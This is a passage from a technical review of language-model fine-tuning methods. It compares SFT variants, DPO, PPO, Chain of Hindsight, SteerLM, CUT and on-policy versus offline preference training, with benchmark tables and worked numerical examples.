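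nSFT's lead was smaller or absent in other comparisons. With 10,000 TextCaps examples, which have short captions, SeVa gained 4.8 points on comprehension and nSFT gained 4.2. On LLaVA-NeXT-13B, a stronger model, nSFT scored 69.7 on MMBench, below both DPO (70.2) and the starting model (70.0). On the same benchmark, PPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 64.3 to 64.7, and nSFT raised it to 65.2. Most of these gaps are under one point and the tables have no error bars, so it is safer to conclude that nSFT matches DPO than that it beats it.

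### What nSFT's gain depends on

GT-DPO is the closest comparison to nSFT because it uses the same captions and the same kind of model answer. But nSFT also has GPT-4's analysis of each mistake. Without the checklist, nSFT's MMBench score fell from 65.0 to 64.4, against 64.3 for the starting model. Removing the reference captions from the loss barely changed the score, which was 64.9, so the gain comes mostly from GPT-4's new questions.

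These ablations don't show whether the questions help because they correct the model's own mistakes. Testing this would require GPT-4 to write the same number of detailed questions from the captions, without seeing the model's description. Another useful control would give DPO the same help by using GPT-4's corrected description as the chosen answer and the model's original as the rejected one.

GPT-4 also works from the reference caption rather than the image, so any mistake or omission in the caption can enter the training data. The method therefore suits tasks with good references and errors that can be stated as facts. Its developers leave open whether it works for text-only goals such as reducing toxicity or changing style.

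Part of plain SFT's disadvantage came from the lack of a KL penalty rather than the lack of negative examples. In an experiment with 5,000 TextCaps examples, continued SFT lowered the score on TextVQA, a benchmark about text in images, from 58.2 to 56.6. Adding a per-token KL penalty raised it to 57.8. DPO's loss includes a reference model and ordinary SFT's does not, so comparing them without this penalty gives DPO an advantage that SFT could easily share. nSFT without the penalty scored 58.1, the same as DPO.

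The preference methods did better on the worst answers. GPT-4 rated the accuracy of 500 held-out answers per dataset from 0 to 10, and the developers averaged the ten lowest ratings. On TextCaps, this average was 0.40 before training, 0.70 after nSFT, 1.13 after GT-DPO and 1.72 after SeVa. The best DPO method also beat nSFT on the other two datasets, though more narrowly. For the ten best answers, nSFT was ahead on both captioning datasets and tied on book covers. The developers attribute this to DPO explicitly penalizing bad answers, whereas nSFT's training signal is still positive. Ten answers are a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with the two losses, and it matters for applications where a rare serious error does more harm than a slightly worse average.

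All of these results come from the method's developers. The closest recent comparison by other researchers covers a different task and does not include nSFT.

### Saying what to avoid without saying what to answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" A good reply is a different answer of the right kind, here a city other than Madrid. When eight current models had answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases.

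They trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of ordinary and negated questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. Unlikelihood training only lowered the probability of the original answer. SFT trained the model on a replacement answer borrowed from another question about the same kind of fact. DPO used the borrowed answer as the chosen response and the original answer as the rejected one. Every method also penalized changes to the model's predictions on ordinary questions. The table gives results on held-out PopQA questions in percent. The third column is the product of the first two, and diversity is 100 minus the share of the most common reply within each kind of answer.

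| Method | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Changed and of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.1 | 99.7 | 58.0 | 90.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 75.2 |
| SFT | 96.8 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 8.0 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 73.6 |
| Adaptive logit inversion | 96.6 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 86.5 |

Unlikelihood and DPO left the model worse than before on the combined measure, even though both almost eliminated the original answer. The probability removed from "Madrid" often went to something other than a city. The same happened on the five benchmarks that training hadn't covered, where only 57.7% of the changed answers were of the right kind after unlikelihood training and 52.6% after DPO. DPO did worse than unlikelihood here despite having a chosen answer. However, the chosen answers were arbitrary replacements, and Yoon and colleagues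 started DPO from the base model without first running SFT on those answers, so a different training setup might do better.

SFT avoided this failure because its targets were always of the right kind, but its answers lacked diversity. Within a typical group, one reply accounted for about 92% of them. This is probably because the borrowed targets had no connection to the particular question, so the model could learn little beyond which answers are common. A model that always picks its most probable answer then repeats one of them. When the original answer was also the model's usual replacement, SFT made the result worse, lowering the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

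Yoon and colleagues' own method, adaptive logit inversion training, is a supervised method with a better target. For the first token of the answer, a frozen copy of the model computes logits for the ordinary question, $\ell$, and for the negated question, $\ell_{\text{neg}}$. The target logits are

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell + k\,(\ell_{\text{neg}} - \ell), \qquad k \ge 1$$

Training then moves the model's distribution towards the one these logits define. Suppose "Madrid" and "Paris" have logits of 8 and 3 for the ordinary question and 6 and 5 for the negated one. Negating the question moves the logits in the right direction, but "Madrid" still leads. The method picks the smallest $k$ that puts "Paris" ahead by 5, the margin by which "Madrid" originally led. That gives $k = 2.5$ and logits of 3 for "Madrid" and 8 for "Paris".

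So on this task, including a negative term mattered less than whether the training target included the answer the model should give instead. The comparison covered only one model and short factual answers, and the method that did best was the researchers' own.

### Chain of Hindsight

With quality labels, a model can train on bad answers without an unlikelihood term. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a worse and a better answer into one training sequence with their labels, for example the question, "Bad:", the worse answer, "Good:", and the better answer. The loss applies to the answers but not to the label words. At inference, the prompt ends with "Good:".

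The model sees the worse answer while it learns to predict the better one, so it can learn what distinguishes the two. But answers in preference datasets are often alike, so the model can also lower its loss by copying most of the worse answer, which teaches it nothing about quality. Liu and colleagues reduced this copying by hiding a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. They also varied the wording and order of the labels, so some sequences put the better answer first. That order matters because the prompt contains no worse answer when the model is used.

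The researchers started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and OPT, and used human comparisons from three datasets. Seventy-five hired raters compared the resulting models' summaries and dialogues and could declare a tie. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each side won, averaged over the rating criteria.

| Opponent | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: opponent | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: opponent |
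|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 57.5 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| SFT on good answers | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| SFT with a single label per answer | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

SFT with unlikelihood lost by about as much as the pretrained model did on summaries, and by more on dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues similarly got meaningless text from a plain unlikelihood term. This crude way of using negative examples was the weakest form of enriched SFT in these experiments.

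The win over RLHF is harder to interpret. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight led plain SFT by 15.8 points and RLHF by 14.5, so the RLHF model may have improved little on SFT. Liu and colleagues tuned PPO as well as they could, but PPO is difficult to tune, and a stronger implementation might have won. The paper also predates DPO by a few months, so it has no DPO baseline.

Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT on small models and outperformed it only on larger ones, presumably because small models make poor use of what is in their context. In another comparison, it performed about as well as Koala, a model trained with plain SFT on conversations with ChatGPT. Training on better answers therefore helped about as much as adding labels to weaker answers, and combining the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone. Chain of Hindsight also uses longer sequences than SFT, so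 training takes more compute.

### SteerLM and offline conditional alignment

A label can be a score instead of a word. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented an alternative to RLHF that uses several scores per answer. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), developers train an attribute prediction model on human ratings, then use it to score a large collection of prompts and answers. They use SFT to train the language model to produce each answer given the prompt and the scores. Developers, or even users, can then ask for answers with particular scores. Developers can also sample answers from the new model and fine-tune it on those.

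Rating each quality separately addresses the length problem that affects preference training. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06). A model trained on such labels can be asked for high helpfulness and low verbosity together, whereas a preference pair doesn't show whether the winner won because of its length. This approach needs good labels, which are expensive. Raters' agreement on helpfulness was at first only 0.465, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.791 after clearer guidelines, several ratings per answer and the removal of about half of all annotations.

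The published comparisons with RLHF are weak evidence. NVIDIA, which developed SteerLM, reports an average of 655.75 on the Vicuna benchmark for its 43-billion-parameter model, compared with 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF. The two models differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), an independent test, was less favourable to SteerLM. It includes a version trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, whose answers had very high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is. This means that the model had moved far from the SFT model, while the DPO model stayed close to it. The test is not a strict replication, because the original SteerLM trains on answers from existing datasets and this implementation differed. SteerLM-style training is still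 a useful baseline for controlling style and content. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses it as a baseline, training Pythia-2.8B on 361,018 conversations with lists of attributes and levels in the prompt.

The most direct comparison with PPO comes from Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to score about 100,000 existing answers. Starting from an SFT model with 8 billion parameters, they then tried three ways of using the scores, each with a loss similar to SFT's:

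- Filtering keeps only the answers with above-average scores.
- Reward-weighted regression keeps every answer and multiplies its loss by $\exp(R/5)$, where $R$ is the score.
- Conditional alignment writes the score into the prompt, trains on every answer, and asks for a score of 5.0 at use time.

GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 test prompts from 1 to 10. Conditional alignment averaged 7.06, PPO 7.02, SFT 6.45, filtering 6.05 and reward-weighted regression 5.62. PPO took 730 GPU hours and conditional alignment took 65. The researchers also ranked the answers themselves and again found conditional alignment level with PPO.

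All three supervised methods used the same reward model and the same answers, so how they used the scores made a large difference. Filtering and weighting only change how much the model imitates each answer, while the conditional model could also learn how answers with high and low scores differ. Some of the gap may reflect length, though. In a published example about automation and jobs, the reward-weighted model's whole answer was "Technological progress", while the conditional model wrote a paragraph. The judging prompt included an instruction to ignore length, but this doesn't remove GPT-4's bias as a judge.

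### Why asking for the best label has a ceiling

If SFT with labels succeeds completely, the model that receives the label "good" reproduces the good answers in the data, with the same average quality. Bayes' rule gives the distribution:

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the training data, and $P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ is the chance that raters label answer $y$ good. Suppose again that answers A, B and C appear in the data with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and that raters call them good 90%, 10% and 30% of the time. The share of good labels is 0.18 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.36, so the model that receives "good" gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.08 and C 0.42. A's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.50, but the model still gives C, which raters usually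 reject, in about four replies out of ten.

Preference optimization lets a developer choose how strongly to favour the better answers, while training on labels gives a fixed strength. The best solution to RLHF's penalized objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r/\beta)$. If the reference model matches the data, the reward is $r = \log P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ and $\beta = 1$, this is the distribution that the "good" label produces. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 raises the probability of A to 0.97. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) treats training on labels as offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of scored examples and so also depends on what that set contains.

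The ceiling applies to overall quality, not to each prompt. If the training data contain only poor answers to one question but excellent answers to similar ones, a model given the top label may answer the first question better than any of the training answers to it. Finer labels also help, because "excellent" selects a narrower group of answers than "good".

A developer can also ask for a score above the training range. Most of Hu and colleagues' scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but they found that asking for 5.0 was the better choice in their evaluation. The loss specifies almost nothing about what a score of 5.0 should produce, so the result depends on how the network extends the pattern. They list behaviour outside the training distribution as an unsolved problem. In the delta-learning experiment with bold headings, preference training went beyond its data without any such request and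 overshot badly.

The original SteerLM training has a related gap. It teaches the model to associate labels with answers but doesn't check afterwards whether the model's own answers have the requested attributes. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues extended it with SteerLM 2.0, which uses the reward model's scores on several attributes during training.

### Written feedback

The simplest way to use comments in SFT is imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), described in the first section, which trains on rewritten answers. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* reports that 100 human-written comments were enough to bring a GPT-3 model to roughly human level on summaries. A larger follow-up from 2023 found that the gains grew with the amount of feedback and that ILF did better than SFT on human-written summaries. Combining ILF with comparisons, by using a reward model to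 pick the best of many sampled summaries, worked better than either kind of feedback alone. Constitutional AI uses a similar cycle of criticism and revision to make models less harmful.

Both ILF papers predate DPO, so neither compares ILF with it. The comparison would be easy to design because every ILF example already contains an original answer and an improved one. A developer could train one copy of the model with SFT on the improved answers and another with DPO on the pairs.

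Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback*, ran the DPO half of that experiment. They had GPT-3.5 give three kinds of feedback on Vicuna-7B's answers: a critique that Vicuna used to rewrite its answer, a direct rewrite by GPT-3.5, and a choice between two answers. They turned all three into preference pairs and trained with PPO and with DPO. GPT-4 rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5. Vicuna scored 3.49 before training. After PPO, it scored 3.77 with critiques, 3.80 with rewrites and 3.82 with choices. After DPO, it scored 3.77 with critiques and 3.68 with choices. The paper's four scores for DPO on rewrites are identical to those for PPO on rewrites, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

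These small differences suggest that the kind of feedback matters little once it has been converted to a pair. Yu and colleagues got higher scores, 4.10 with PPO and 4.37 with DPO, by using critiques for questions they classed as easy, rewrites for medium ones and choices for hard ones. Most of the gain was on summaries. The experiment didn't include an SFT model trained on the rewrites, so it doesn't show how much the preference loss contributed.

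Turning a comment into a pair loses much of its content, such as which words were wrong. Contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), from the 2023 paper *Reasons to Reject?*, is designed to keep this information. The model learns to produce answers that match a judgement. It can then estimate how likely each token of a bad answer is given the real negative judgement and given an invented positive one. A token that is much more likely under the negative judgement is probably part of the error. CUT applies an unlikelihood term to those tokens and an ordinary likelihood term to the rest.

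Suppose that in the wrong answer about the Moon, "The thick air near the horizon works like a magnifying glass", the token "magnifying" has a probability of 0.30 after the comment "Air does not magnify the Moon" and 0.05 after praise. The ratio is 6, so CUT penalizes the token. If "horizon" has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, CUT trains on it as usual. DPO would lower both tokens with equal weight wherever the chosen answer doesn't share them. Penalizing only some tokens limits the damage an unlikelihood term can do, but the model must understand the judgement well enough for these probabilities to show which words are wrong. A small model might penalize correct words instead.

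The paper reports that training on 1,317 written judgements was enough for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to beat DaVinci003, a much larger OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval. Repeated rounds of training on new judgements of its own answers raised the chat version's score from 81.09 to above 91. These scores come from the original AlpacaEval, which had no length correction, and they look higher than current ones because the benchmark used a weaker opponent at the time. The paper concludes that judgements have more potential than rewards. But the later rounds used judgements of the model's latest answers, so the improvement could be due as much to on-policy data as to the written form of the feedback.

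Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect from wording. They compared labels in full sentences, such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary", with bare labels. People preferred the model trained with sentences in 15.1% of comparisons and the model trained with bare labels in 10.6%, and 74.3% were ties. The sentences came from fixed templates and added no information beyond the rating, so the experiment tested phrasing, not the value of specific criticism.

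There is no widely known independent replication of the results for Chain of Hindsight, ILF or CUT, and the models in the original experiments are now several generations old. Current models are much better than GPT-J at interpreting instructions and criticism, which should help every method that relies on a label or comment in the context. They should also produce better answers for preference methods to train on, so it is uncertain which approach would gain more.

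## Do the gains come from the loss or from training on the model's own answers?

Much of the gain comes from training on the model's own answers, provided those answers are already reasonably good. In the main controlled test, the same preference loss worked better on fresh samples than on a fixed dataset across all four datasets. Weak models, however, gained more from other models' answers. SFT on a model's own best answers came close to DPO in one experiment and fell far short in another.

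### What fresh samples change

RLHF uses a different loss from plain SFT, and it also trains on answers that the model writes during training. These answers keep the training data focused on the model's current mistakes. In the three-answer example, after ten DPO steps on the pair of A and B, the model gives A in 62% of its replies, B in under 5% and C in 34%. If raters prefer A to C, C is now the main mistake, but no pair in the dataset contains it. If the trainer sampled new pairs from the model at this point, 83% of the pairs with two different answers would compare A with C.

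The source of the answers also affects the unlikelihood term. A step against an answer that the model almost never gives mostly causes the squeezing described earlier. When the model has just written the rejected answer itself, the step lowers the probability of a bad answer that the model is likely to give again.

When the model writes both answers in a pair, the choice between SFT and DPO also matters less than one might expect. Averaged over a model's own samples, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, because the probabilities must always add up to one. A fresh pair consists of two such samples, one of which a judge labels as chosen. The averages for the two labels therefore cancel:

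$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the weight $\beta/2$. If the model samples both answers in each pair, the average gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities sum to zero, so DPO's average gradient is exactly $\beta$ times that of SFT on the chosen answers. For example, suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 for answers A, B and C, and raters rank A above C and C above B. With $\beta = 1$ and a learning rate of 1, the average step under either loss changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.16, −0.21 and +0.05.

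The equality fails on a fixed dataset. On the single pair of A and B, SFT lowers C's logit, while DPO leaves it unchanged. The equality also becomes approximate later in training, when DPO weights pairs differently. It holds only on average, and in a small batch DPO's rejected term removes some of the sampling noise.

### The same loss with two sources of answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of where the answers come from by training with the same loss, IPO, both offline and online. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs, while the online version sampled two answers per prompt from the current model at every step.

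The experiments used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter model, trained on the human comparisons, stood in for human raters and relabelled every pair. The offline run trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online run, a 770-million-parameter preference model was trained on the same pairs and then labelled the new answers generated during training. The online method therefore received no extra information from the simulated raters. In most reinforcement learning, new actions bring new rewards from the environment, so an advantage for online training is unsurprising there.

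More aggressive training moves a model further from its starting point, which can make a method look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the source of its data. Tang and colleagues therefore compared models at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They measured performance as the win rate on 2,048 prompts against a strong baseline that had been trained online with direct access to the 11-billion-parameter judge.

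With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, because each method eventually exploited errors in its training signal. At a given divergence, the online models generally won more often, and their peak win rate was higher on every dataset. The gap in peaks was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. Offline training also had an advantage in tuning, because its results pool several learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths, while the online method used one setting throughout.

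### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it shows the model a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run. Training offline on those pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between machines. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the online advantage disappeared, even though the answers and labels were identical. On Chatbot Arena, however, the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data only have to come from roughly the current model.

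The quality of the original answers does not explain the gap either. The researchers sampled both answers in every pair from a model that had finished online training, and the 11-billion-parameter judge labelled the pairs. Offline training on these much better answers improved the SFT model only slightly. According to the theory behind IPO, training should produce a better model than the one that generated the data, but the theory assumes that the data cover every possible answer. These data covered only a narrow range of answers that the SFT model rarely produced.

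Another possible explanation is that the separate preference model is a better judge than a language model trained offline. It was more accurate, at about 70% to 90% on its training pairs. A language model can also be used as a judge by checking whether its margin for a pair is positive, and the offline models reached 60% to 70% this way. The online models stayed slightly below 50% on the same pairs, yet they wrote better answers. Among the offline models, accuracy had little correlation with the win rate, so how well a model learns to rank a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it learns to write good ones. The chosen answers in the dataset also lost probability in all the runs, most of all in the offline ones, which is another instance of likelihood displacement.

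The test most relevant to SFT replaced IPO with the Best-of-2 loss, which is ordinary SFT on the better of two answers and has no unlikelihood term. Online training kept its advantage on two of the three datasets. On the third, Chatbot Arena, there was little difference, and offline training was slightly ahead at large KL divergences. So the benefit of fresh samples does not require a preference loss, though it varies by dataset.

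Offline Best-of-2 on the shuffled online pairs roughly matched the online run, but offline IPO on the same kind of data did not. This is probably because IPO's unlikelihood term acts on rejected answers from every stage of training, including ones the current model does not yet produce or no longer produces. SFT only raises the probability of good answers, which remain useful targets in any order. Developers still couldn't skip online training, because it generates the data to be shuffled.

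Tang and colleagues last tested whether model size explains the gap between online and offline training, repeating the experiments with models of 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, larger models closed much of the gap between online training and offline training on the shuffled online data. The gap between online training and offline training on the original pairs shrank much more slowly. The experiments stop at 11 billion parameters, use an older family of models and limit answers to 128 tokens, so they are weak evidence about today's largest systems.

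A further experiment varied how similar the training answers were to the starting model's own. Offline IPO worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model or a similar model. Pairs from two later stages of online training did worse, despite a clear contrast in quality. The original datasets were hard to beat, probably because the SFT model had trained on all their answers, good and bad, and so wrote similar ones. An easy way to improve offline training may therefore be to sample at least one answer in each pair from the model that is about to be trained.

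### DPO against PPO

Tajwar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2024 paper, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They argued that a model learns more from its own imperfect answers than from better answers by others. They also found, as Tang and colleagues mention, that sampling new answers from the model gives no clear gain if the fixed data already represents the reward model's highest-rated answers well.

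The same question arose in the dispute over whether DPO could replace PPO. DPO needed less compute and many open models used it, but published PPO baselines were often poorly tuned. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues improved the implementation of PPO and found that it beat DPO on both dialogue and programming tasks. Ivison and colleagues also found a small advantage for PPO, up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Both comparisons changed the loss and the source of the answers together, and experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that a good part of PPO's lead comes from training on the model's own answers.

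### When the model's own answers are poor training data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether static answers or the model's own answers work better for training depends on the model. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds. Each round used either static answers from UltraFeedback or answers the model had just written, and the same reward model, PairRM, labelled both. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

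| Model | Start | One round, static | One round, own | Static, then static | Static, then own | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 had already gone through preference training, and its own answers were the better source in both rounds. Phi-2 gained little from any of the training and got worse after a first round on its own answers. Zephyr did best when trained on static answers first and its own answers second, scoring 14 points higher than after two rounds on its own answers.

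Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the first, the model has learned little about what people prefer and needs varied examples. In the second, it can already produce good answers and benefits more from exploring similar ones. They tested this on Zephyr with answer pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied than the static answers. These pairs raised an untrained Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for static data. After a round of training on static data, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more static data.

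The datasets differ in more than variety, so it may simply be that a model should train on its own answers once they are better than the alternative. The researchers' practical test is close to this rule. It uses PairRM to compare each model's answers with the static ones and picks whichever source wins more often. Llama-3's own answers won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The test picked the better source in most cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers, when those answers won 58% of comparisons but static data produced a larger gain.

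Once Zephyr had trained on static data, training on its own answers gave a length-corrected score of 33.3, compared with 29.3 for training on Llama's. The uncorrected win rates were both 37%, so this advantage appears only after correcting for length.

Training on the model's own answers can also make it much worse. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another preference loss, Llama-3's score rose to 28.9 after training on static data, then fell to 12.7 after a round of training on its own answers.

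### Why the data improve as the model improves

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why repeated sampling helps. Their explanation uses coverage, a measure of how well samples from the current model represent the kinds of answers an ideal model would give. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features. Coverage is the smallest number $C$ for which the features vary at most $C$ times as much in the ideal model's answers as in the current model's, so a smaller $C$ means better coverage.

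Suppose a single feature marks whether an answer is good. If a share $p$ of a model's answers is good, the feature's variance is $p(1-p)$. An ideal model that gives good answers half the time has a variance of 0.25. A current model that gives one good answer in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001, so $C$ is about 250 and most pairs contain no good answer. If one round of training raises the share to 10%, $C$ falls to about 2.8, and the next batch of the same size is far more informative.

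Kim and colleagues prove that DPO on fresh samples benefits from this improvement without any special method for exploring new answers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error and $R$ a bound on how far the ideal model lies from the starting one. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, offline training needs at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, while online training needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C = 250$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 25,000 comparisons offline and 4,900 online. The difference arises because poor coverage multiplies the entire number of comparisons needed offline but affects online training only while the model is still bad.

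Both methods still need roughly $C$ comparisons before they learn anything, which fits the results for Phi-2. The proof also assumes a simplified model with fixed features and a judge whose labels always reflect true preferences. With an imperfect reward model, the trained model approaches that reward model's preferences instead. Tang and colleagues found that the preference model became less accurate as the language model moved away from the original data, so a developer cannot expect the full theoretical gain.

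Kim and colleagues then tested DPO on summaries with Pythia-1.4B, with a reward model as the judge. One version drew new pairs in each of five rounds, and the other trained for five passes on the pairs from the first round. Both started with the model's own answers, so the experiment tests the effect of refreshing those answers rather than the effect of using them in the first place. Over five runs, the refreshed version kept improving on average, while the fixed version levelled off and even got worse after the first pass.

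On general chat the difference was smaller. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 32.0 before training. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3 and three rounds of on-policy DPO to 45.4, so off-policy training achieved about 70% of the on-policy gain. Off-policy training also scored slightly higher on two other benchmarks, with 65.6 against 64.5 on science questions and 57.2 against 55.5 on TruthfulQA.

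### How repeated sampling can go wrong

If a model trains on its own answers, any preference it already has can feed back into the next round. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this with IPO, whose best solution has a simple form. Let $s(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ beats an answer drawn from the sampling source. Then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(s(y)/\tau\big)$$

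where $\tau$ is the constant that sets IPO's target margin. The sampling source enters only through $s$, but its effect can be large. Suppose three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and −3. If the source gives each answer equally often, the best one beats a random answer 74% of the time and the middle one 58%. If the source gives them 60%, 35% and 5% of the time, as a fairly good model might, the figures are 61% and 39%. The gap widens from 16 to 22 points. With $\tau = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the best answer over the middle one by 4.8 in the first case and by 9.0 in the second.

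Comparing two good answers with a terrible one does little to show which is better, since both nearly always win. Sampling answers from a good model removes those comparisons, so training separates the good answers more sharply. This sharper separation also reduces variety, because probability concentrates on the top answer.

Over many rounds, the result also depends on the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that if developers replace the reference model with the latest model after every round, and people's preferences follow a consistent order, the model eventually gives a single answer to each prompt. Keeping the original model as part of the reference prevents complete collapse to one answer, but the model can still come close if $\tau$ is small or the samples are mostly fresh.

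Inconsistent preferences cause a different problem. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $0.5 + a$. Let $\lambda$ be the share of fresh samples and $\alpha$ the weight of the latest model in the reference. The model then cycles among the answers instead of settling if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1$$

With a frozen reference ($\alpha = 0$), only fresh samples, $\tau = 0.1$ and $a = 0.2$, the left side is 1.33 and training goes in cycles. If half the samples come from a fixed source instead, the left side falls to 0.33 and training settles.

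Chen and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating the formula for sets of four answers, with preferences derived from HelpSteer ratings. They did not train language models. They created the cyclic preferences by choosing a random quality, such as correctness or verbosity, for each comparison, so the simulations don't show how often real raters produce cycles. But Kim and colleagues' chat experiments, which did train models, give some support to the warning about the reference. A method that measured change from the previous round's model peaked at 43.8 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A modified version that corrected for the accumulated change kept improving slightly, to 44.1.

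### SFT on answers that suit the model

SFT can benefit from answers to which the model already assigns high probability, even when other models wrote them. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) presents a method called GRAPE, which collects answers to each prompt from several models, computes how probable each answer is under the model to be trained, and runs ordinary SFT on the most probable.

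The GRAPE experiments used about 80,800 prompts in programming, mathematics and logic, with candidate answers from the original dataset and six models. Only answers that passed a correctness check were kept. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average over nine benchmark scores was 36.8 after SFT on the original answers and 38.8 after SFT on answers from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the strongest of the six models. SFT on the answers GRAPE selected gave 41.5, while training on three times as many randomly chosen answers gave only 31.7. So an answer's fit to the model being trained mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote it, at least among answers that had passed the correctness check.

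The method selects answers by the probability of the whole text. This favours short answers, so brevity may account for part of the gain. The work shows that SFT on a fixed dataset is a weaker baseline than it needs to be, but because it doesn't test DPO, it doesn't show how SFT on a well-chosen dataset compares with preference training.

GRAPE avoids training a pretrained model on its own samples, predicting that this would reinforce the model's biases and add no new knowledge. The results for Phi-2 match that prediction, so SFT on a model's own answers is mainly an option for models that already answer well.

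### How much does SFT recover?

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) provide the most direct evidence by comparing SFT and DPO on the same model's answers. They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model each wrote 64 answers per prompt in each language, and a reward model scored them. SFT trained on the best-scoring answer. DPO used that answer as the chosen response and one that scored about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected response.

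They also repeated the EuroLLM-9B experiments with the Aya model's answers. The table shows how much each model's score on a set of European language benchmarks changed after training on all seven languages together, averaged over those languages.

| Training | EuroLLM-9B | Aya 3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original dataset's answers | −6.3 | −7.5 |
| SFT on the model's own best answers | 0.0 | −7.4 |
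| DPO on the model's own pairs | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| SFT on Aya's best answers | −6.8 | same as own |
| DPO on Aya's pairs | +0.2 | same as own |

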